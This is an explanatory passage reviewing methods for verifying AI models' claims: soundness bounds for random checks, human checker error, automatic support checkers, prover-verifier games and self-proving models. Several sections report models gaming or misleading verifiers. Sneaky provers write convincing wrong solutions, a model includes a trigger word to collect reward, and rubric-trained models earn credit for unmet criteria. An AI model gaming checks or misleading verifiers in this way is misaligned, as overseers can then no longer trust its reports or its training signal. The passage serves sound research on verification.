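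The soundness theorem is that if a schedule is bad, its value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the model adapts its answers. The proof resembles the gambler's argument behind confidence sequences. If the schedule is bad and the current value is M, the next value is M/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise 0, so its average is at most M. Since the value starts at 1, its average can't exceed 1, even if an organizer stops when it reaches 20. A chance above 5% of reaching 20 would push that average above 1. The proof doesn't require the rounds to be independent.

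### What mistakes cost a true claim

Mistakes can also make a good schedule fail. If an honest model always supplies the right entries, a good schedule is certain to pass n checks only when the organizer carries out all n correctly, which has a guaranteed probability of cⁿ. The table compares random draws with going through the ten requirements once.

| Chance of checking correctly (c) | Random draws: passes needed | Random draws: good schedules accepted, at least | Whole list once: bad schedules accepted, at most | Whole list once: good schedules accepted, at least |
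|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 29 | 75% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 31 | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 3% | 10% | 35% |

These guarantees are pessimistic because they assume the organizer always makes the worst mistake, missing a conflict in a bad schedule or seeing a nonexistent one in a good schedule. An organizer whose mistakes nearly always favour passing would accept far more than 3% of good schedules.

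The guarantee is much weaker for long lists. In one of the paper's examples, there are 100 requirements, c is 0.9, and the organizer draws one question in five at random and lets the conversation determine the rest. Acceptance then takes 1,663 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is about 8 × 10⁻⁷⁷.

Repeating failed checks would make a good schedule more likely to be accepted. Suppose the organizer rejects a schedule only if the same check fails twice, and each attempt is correct with probability at least 0.9 regardless of the other's result. The organizer then catches a broken requirement at least 81% of the time when it is drawn, so q̄ is 0.919 and acceptance takes 36 rounds. A good schedule fails a round at most 1% of the time, which raises its guaranteed chance of acceptance from 3% to 70%. But someone who misreads a confusing record once may well misread it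 again, so a second person should repeat the check.

### Small checks and large ones

A single check of a whole claim may be exact and still unreliable. If a person carries it out correctly 94% of the time, the bound on how often a false claim passes can be no lower than 6%. Several weaker checks can do better because their bounds multiply.

Zhang and colleagues model the chance of checking correctly as

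c = f × e^(−load/r),

where f grows with effort and expertise, load is how much the person has to read and keep in mind, and r grows with expertise. They apply this to a product of two 20 × 20 matrices, with the same total effort for both methods and an arithmetic tool to help. They aim to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones.

Multiplying the matrices directly gives a c of 0.938, so a wrong product may pass 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to 3.3%. They also accept a correct product at least 91% of the time, even if the honest prover answers adequately in only 99% of rounds. Four rounds would miss the target for wrong products, and six would miss the target for correct ones.

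Splitting up a check leaves less effort for each part and requires a true claim to pass every part, so it helps only if each part is much easier than the whole. The matrix result depends on the assumed loads. If direct multiplication had half its assumed load, it would also meet both targets.

Nobody has measured these quantities for people reviewing a model's claims, and the evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, argues that reviewers become more lenient and less reliable when they have less time per item, which would mainly harm soundness. But *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no change over a session in people's accuracy at judging which of two texts was written with AI help. Their accuracy was close to chance throughout, so it could not have fallen much.

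Measuring c precisely takes many trials. In Lijo's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught the wrong figure in 48% of briefs when it had three lookups. With nine lookups, enough to check every line, it caught the wrong figure in all 25 briefs, so it apparently recognised the error whenever it looked in the right place. But that result shows only that c is above about 0.89, with 95% confidence. Showing that c is above 0.99 would take 299 checks without a mistake.

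### Simulations with a model as verifier

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model, the verifier, questions another, the prover, about its answer. The simulations used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They counted how often the verifier accepted an answer that the prover had never changed.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
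|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

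On GPQA Diamond, Haiku was 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. On the harder questions, its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which first reported these runs, attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge.

In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 answers in one test and 18 in the other, a lower rate than for Sonnet's honest mistakes. That may be because the honest mistakes were on questions that were hard for both models, while some of the deliberate ones were on easy questions.

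None of these simulations tests the theorem. The verifier did not carry out prescribed checks or keep an evidence value, and no person took part. The two kinds of deception are also a tiny sample of what a prover could try.

### People checking one step at a time

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) had people carry out small checks in an experiment on a method they called factored evaluation. An expert read a film review and wrote a true or false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations to counter each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did.

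Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimates usually leaned towards belief, even for false claims. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. With the best settings, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed, for an accuracy of 69%, compared with 59% and 55% for two other settings. The researchers chose the best settings after seeing the results, so 69% is probably too high.

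The arguments had about four steps each. If each step of a true argument independently has an 81% chance of passing, the whole argument passes about 42% of the time, which matches the share of true claims that passed here.

With one of the other settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Giving judges less to read made it harder for them to notice what the selected quotations left out.

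Experts also make mistakes when they check claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Some of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, and the specialists were right on 60.8% of them. Four in five of the test items were unsupported, so marking them all as unsupported would have been right 80% of the time.

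The specialists then reviewed disputes in which an AI agent disagreed with the current label and submitted evidence. After four rounds, accuracy on the test items had risen to 90.9%. The agents also became more capable from round to round, so the gain was not due to the specialists alone. Still, as in debate, judging a specific objection seems to be easier than finding the error without help.

People supervising an agent as it works can also miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants and their agent completed twelve attempts at one task, and ten were wrong. The agent had assumed that the user did not live in Washington, and only two participants noticed.

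### Automatic support checkers

A program can check without fatigue whether a source supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for such programs, has a test set of 29,320 claims with source documents and human labels, drawn from 11 datasets. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject.

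In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a score of 79.5% for their product GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three commercial models. This matched the best published score. Guessing would score 50%. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones, so a supported claim was about 3.6 times as likely to pass as an unsupported one.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of text. GauntletScore caught 93% of unsupported claims in a dataset based on Wikipedia citations, but only 33 of 57, or 58%, in multi-sentence summaries of news articles. These summaries were mostly right, with one wrong detail. One of its three models, used alone, caught just 21 of the 57.

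Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In the largest dataset, 15,102 claims were supported and 1,269 were not. GauntletScore caught 91% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 15% of the supported ones, so about two thirds of its roughly 3,400 rejections were mistakes. A rater who followed up every rejection would spend most of that time on supported claims.

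*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a legal citation checker with two people trained in law. On the 131 claims where the two people agreed, 80% of the claims the checker flagged deserved a flag (precision 0.80), and it flagged 88% of those that deserved one (recall 0.88). Both people were collaborators on the project, and they judged only claims that the tool had already extracted from the answers.

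The checker's recall of 0.88 would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers drew equal numbers of claims from the checker's four verdicts, three of which count as flags, so about three quarters of the sample was flagged. The published rates imply that the two people found fault with 11 of the 35 claims the checker had passed. If the checker passed 80% of claims in ordinary use, and the error rates among passed and flagged claims stayed the same, its recall would be about 0.39. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 35 passed claims, but a pass from this checker is much weaker evidence than a recall of 0.88 suggests.

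### Why average accuracy is not soundness

GauntletScore's 77.2% rejection rate is an average over unsupported claims that nobody wrote to fool it. A prover could reword a false claim and submit whichever version passes. If each version had an independent 22.8% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 92% of the time. Real rewordings are not independent, so some claims would never pass. But a prover that finds a wording the checker reliably wrongly accepts can reuse it.

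*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore treats robustness under optimisation as a separate requirement for a verifier, in addition to being sound on ordinary claims and cheap to run. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of flawed automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Let a be the chance that a checker rewards a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If its errors are otherwise random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is

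J = 1 − a − b.

A balanced accuracy of 79.5% gives a J of about 0.59. The reward still favours right answers, so random errors mostly slow training down. In one reviewed study, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when every reward was correct.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In a controlled arithmetic experiment from the same review, the checker also rewarded any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

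A checker's error rates can also change when the model it checks changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. For this reason, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns against relying on agreement rates measured before training. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test for AI agents, an agent trained against the model judge learned to exploit a blind spot, which the developers fixed by adding another check.

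A prover may not need to fool the checker to score well. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* once ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model that checks claims against documents, as the best performer. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maximize the share of its sentences that this checker found supported. That share rose from 87% to 99%, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the portion copied from the sources rose from 39% to 73%.

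Copied sentences are usually supported, so the checker was mostly right about them. But the answers became less useful, containing 27.6% of the expected short answers, down from 45.5%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

The organizer's false-pass bound doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from a random draw that the model can't influence. The chance of checking correctly is harder to protect, because the guarantee holds only if c is a lower limit on that chance even when the model presents accurate records in the most confusing way it can. The organizer can reduce this risk by having a program find the two entries and display them side by side in a fixed format, so that the model can't affect how they look.

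## Training models to give evidence that can be checked

A developer can also train a model to give evidence that a weaker verifier can check. DeepMind did this with GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations. But training against human raters can also teach a model to mislead them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the prover and the verifier together, so that the verifier learns to resist misleading evidence from the prover.

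### Who moves first

In their game, the prover and the verifier are both neural networks. The verifier earns reward for a correct verdict on each claim. The prover earns reward when the verifier accepts the claim, whether or not it is true. The two therefore cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones.

A player's strategy in this game is its full set of network weights, which determines how it responds to every claim. What the players learn depends on which of them has to choose a strategy first.

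| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first, before seeing any claim | A complete and sound check |
| Both choose at once, before seeing any claim | Possibly a sound check, but the verifier may also ignore the prover for good |
| The prover chooses first, and the verifier has not seen the claims | Evidence that reveals nothing |
| The verifier already knows the claim and its answer | A verifier that repeats the answer and learns no check |

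In one experiment, each claim was that a small red and blue image contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested which part. If the verifier commits to saying yes only when it sees a blue plus there, the prover's best reply is to point to the plus if there is one, and it can't succeed if there isn't. If the verifier commits to accepting any patch that is mostly blue, the prover will find such patches in images without a blue plus. A verifier that anticipates this chooses the strict rule, much as an employer gains by announcing a bar of 2/3 before workers decide which job to show.

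A prover that has to move first does best by giving evidence that reveals nothing. Its penalty in the game is −ln p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the claims are true. If the prover's evidence leads the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 90% on half the claims and 10% on the rest, the average penalty is 1.20. If the evidence reveals nothing, the verifier stays at 50% on every claim and the penalty is 0.69.

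In practice, the two networks take turns updating, so neither strictly moves first. Anil and colleagues therefore tested the result by freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover against it. They also optimised the prover's messages directly. In the image task, at least 99% of the claims the verifier accepted were still true. A verifier trained with a prover that argued only for right answers could be fooled on every false claim. The researchers acknowledge that their search might have missed some false proofs.

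### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, played a version of this game at OpenAI with language models and grade-school mathematics problems. One large model played two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and as the sneaky prover, for solutions that were wrong and convincing. The main verifier was a model built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had two steps:

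1. The researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against that verifier, then added its solutions to the collection for the next round.

For comparison, a model trained only to get the right answer became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on, but faster and more accurate over the rounds of the helpful prover's training. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

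In a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them. This suggests that errors that fool a small model also tend to fool a hurried person.

The results depended on the game's reward scheme and the size of the verifier. Under one scheme, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding any mistakes. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. The researchers also needed the right answer to every training problem, and a developer doesn't have that for a claim like "this water company has managed its debt prudently".

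### The accuracy cost of legibility

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. They suspected that it arose partly because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier, and they suggested having another model write the explanation.

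Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier, with a penalty for changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%, but this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of translation, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof.

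The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of its answers. That is acceptable if the verifier rejects them, since completeness requires only that correct answers pass. A translated proof may also differ from the solver's own reasoning, but this doesn't matter because a verifier can check the factors 83 and 97 by multiplying them, however the prover found them.

However, the models were small and dated, and Kim and Lee did no tests with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but a solution that is merely persuasive might look that way too. The 45-second test would have to be repeated to find out whether people judge the translations more accurately.

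### Verifiers that learn to ask questions

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier send questions to the prover, which in theory extends the class of problems the game can handle from NP to PSPACE. The paper also shows that the 2021 guarantee can fail once its restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed.

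Hammond and Adam-Day's game scores both players on the worst case. If one claim in a thousand is false in an unusual way, a verifier that always accepts it loses only 0.1% of its average accuracy, but it fails completely on the worst claim. They prove that a verifier-first solution to the worst-case game is equivalent, up to a small tolerance, to a valid interactive proof. Such a solution is hard to find because the training data may not include the worst claim. Their experiments used simpler training methods than the theory calls for.

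In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. It became almost perfect when it could question a single prover, but the one-message game did not help. A simple strategy is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini questioned GPT-4o about whether short programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. But a different training procedure made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the 11% probably reflects a poorly trained baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a safety guarantee, and note that it trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one.

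### Questioning without training

*Trust but Verify*, the source of the simulations with Claude, GPT and Gemini models described earlier, uses no training. The prover supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the most doubtful subclaim, and the exchange can last up to twelve turns. On GPQA Diamond, 84 to 98% of the answers that the verifier accepted unchanged were right, depending on the models.

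Asking the same model repeatedly gives a similar signal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all eight times on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. On 77% of the questions, the answer held up under Claude Haiku 4.5's questioning, and 84.2% of those answers were right, but this took about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods caught different mistakes, and 96.3% of the answers that both favoured were right.

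The questioning worked only where the verifier was competent in the field. On Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right, the paper suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 76.7% of the mathematics answers that the verifier accepted were right, compared with 27.6% of those it did not accept. In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the others (31.2% compared with 55.6%), though there were only 25 questions. The protocol also assumes that the prover defends the answer it actually rates highest, so it offers no guarantee against a prover that doesn't.

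### Self-proving models

Soundness doesn't depend on training if the verifier is a fixed program that somebody has proved sound. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover and call the result a self-proving model.

In one experiment, a very small language model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each answer with two integer multipliers, as the extended version of Euclid's algorithm does. Multiplying each number by its multiplier and adding the results must give the answer. If the model answers 7 for 1,071 and 462, when the right answer is 21, no multipliers will pass this check, because every such sum is a multiple of 21.

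The model never proves a wrong answer, however well or badly it is trained, and this was already true before training. A badly trained model fails to prove its correct answers, and better training only makes it find valid multipliers more often.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for each accepted proof | 98.9% | 78.3% |
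| Imitating valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

When the model had received only the simplest training on proofs, the verifier had to reject more than a third of its answers even though they were correct. Showing the model the intermediate steps of Euclid's method nearly eliminated these rejections. Rewarding the model for accepted proofs also helped, but slowly, and this works only if the model already produces some valid proofs by chance.

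The acceptance rate also gives a lower bound on accuracy. If the verifier accepts a share β of the answers and has a soundness error of s, at least a share β − s must be correct. Here s is 0, so a developer who sees 96% of the proofs pass knows that at least 96% of the answers are right, without looking any of them up. A user can also discard every answer that lacks a valid proof, but could not tell which answers to discard from knowing only that the average accuracy is 99.8%.

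Models that write proofs in Lean are self-proving in the same sense. Amit and colleagues also regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train models in mathematics and programming, as a version of their method. In mathematics, though, this training usually checks the model's final answer against a stored one. That check can reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and someone with a new question can't use it because there is no stored answer.

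### What training does to a fixed check

Training against any fixed check rewards whatever passes it. If the check is sound, only true claims pass, so a model cannot earn reward for a false one. It could still earn reward by proving trivial claims, if it chooses its own, or by satisfying a formal rule that doesn't capture what the developer meant. A learned check also accepts some false claims, and a model trained against it is in effect searching for them over many attempts.

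*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-written rules with language models for checking mathematical answers against a stored answer. When the rules accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of right answers on average, often because these were written differently from the stored answer, and they rejected more from stronger models. Adding a small language model to reconsider the rejected answers raised the trained model's average test score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

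The researchers then trained that small checker to be more accurate. It did better on a fixed set of answers, but the model in training learned to exploit it, and the best score fell to 55.6%. Accuracy on a fixed set therefore did not reliably predict how well the checker would work in training. Checkers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were harder to exploit.

However, hand-written rules are not always an option. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that using a strong model as the verifier becomes highly important when answers are hard to check. For open questions in medicine or science, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a model marks as met or unmet.

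In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against a weak and a strong rubric grader. Three leading models independently judged the same answers but did not influence the training. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the model had just started to get credit for but that all three judges rated as unmet.

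| Grader and subject | Share of new credit that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, which count only new credit, but the difference shows that an average error rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn. The weak grader's reward kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model trained against the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement by the end. Larger models showed the same pattern. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer only partly met a criterion.

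A better grader can't make up for something missing from the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that after a model was trained with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should mention. The trained model mentioned more of them, but its answers became longer, less relevant and less accurate, which the rubric hardly penalised. The additions were similar to true claims used to pad a report, but some of them were false.

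Developers have several partial remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a model judge so that they can see when a model in training begins to exploit them. They are also testing an AI agent that searches training records for the point where exploitation begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies from step to step, but this cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote down. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.
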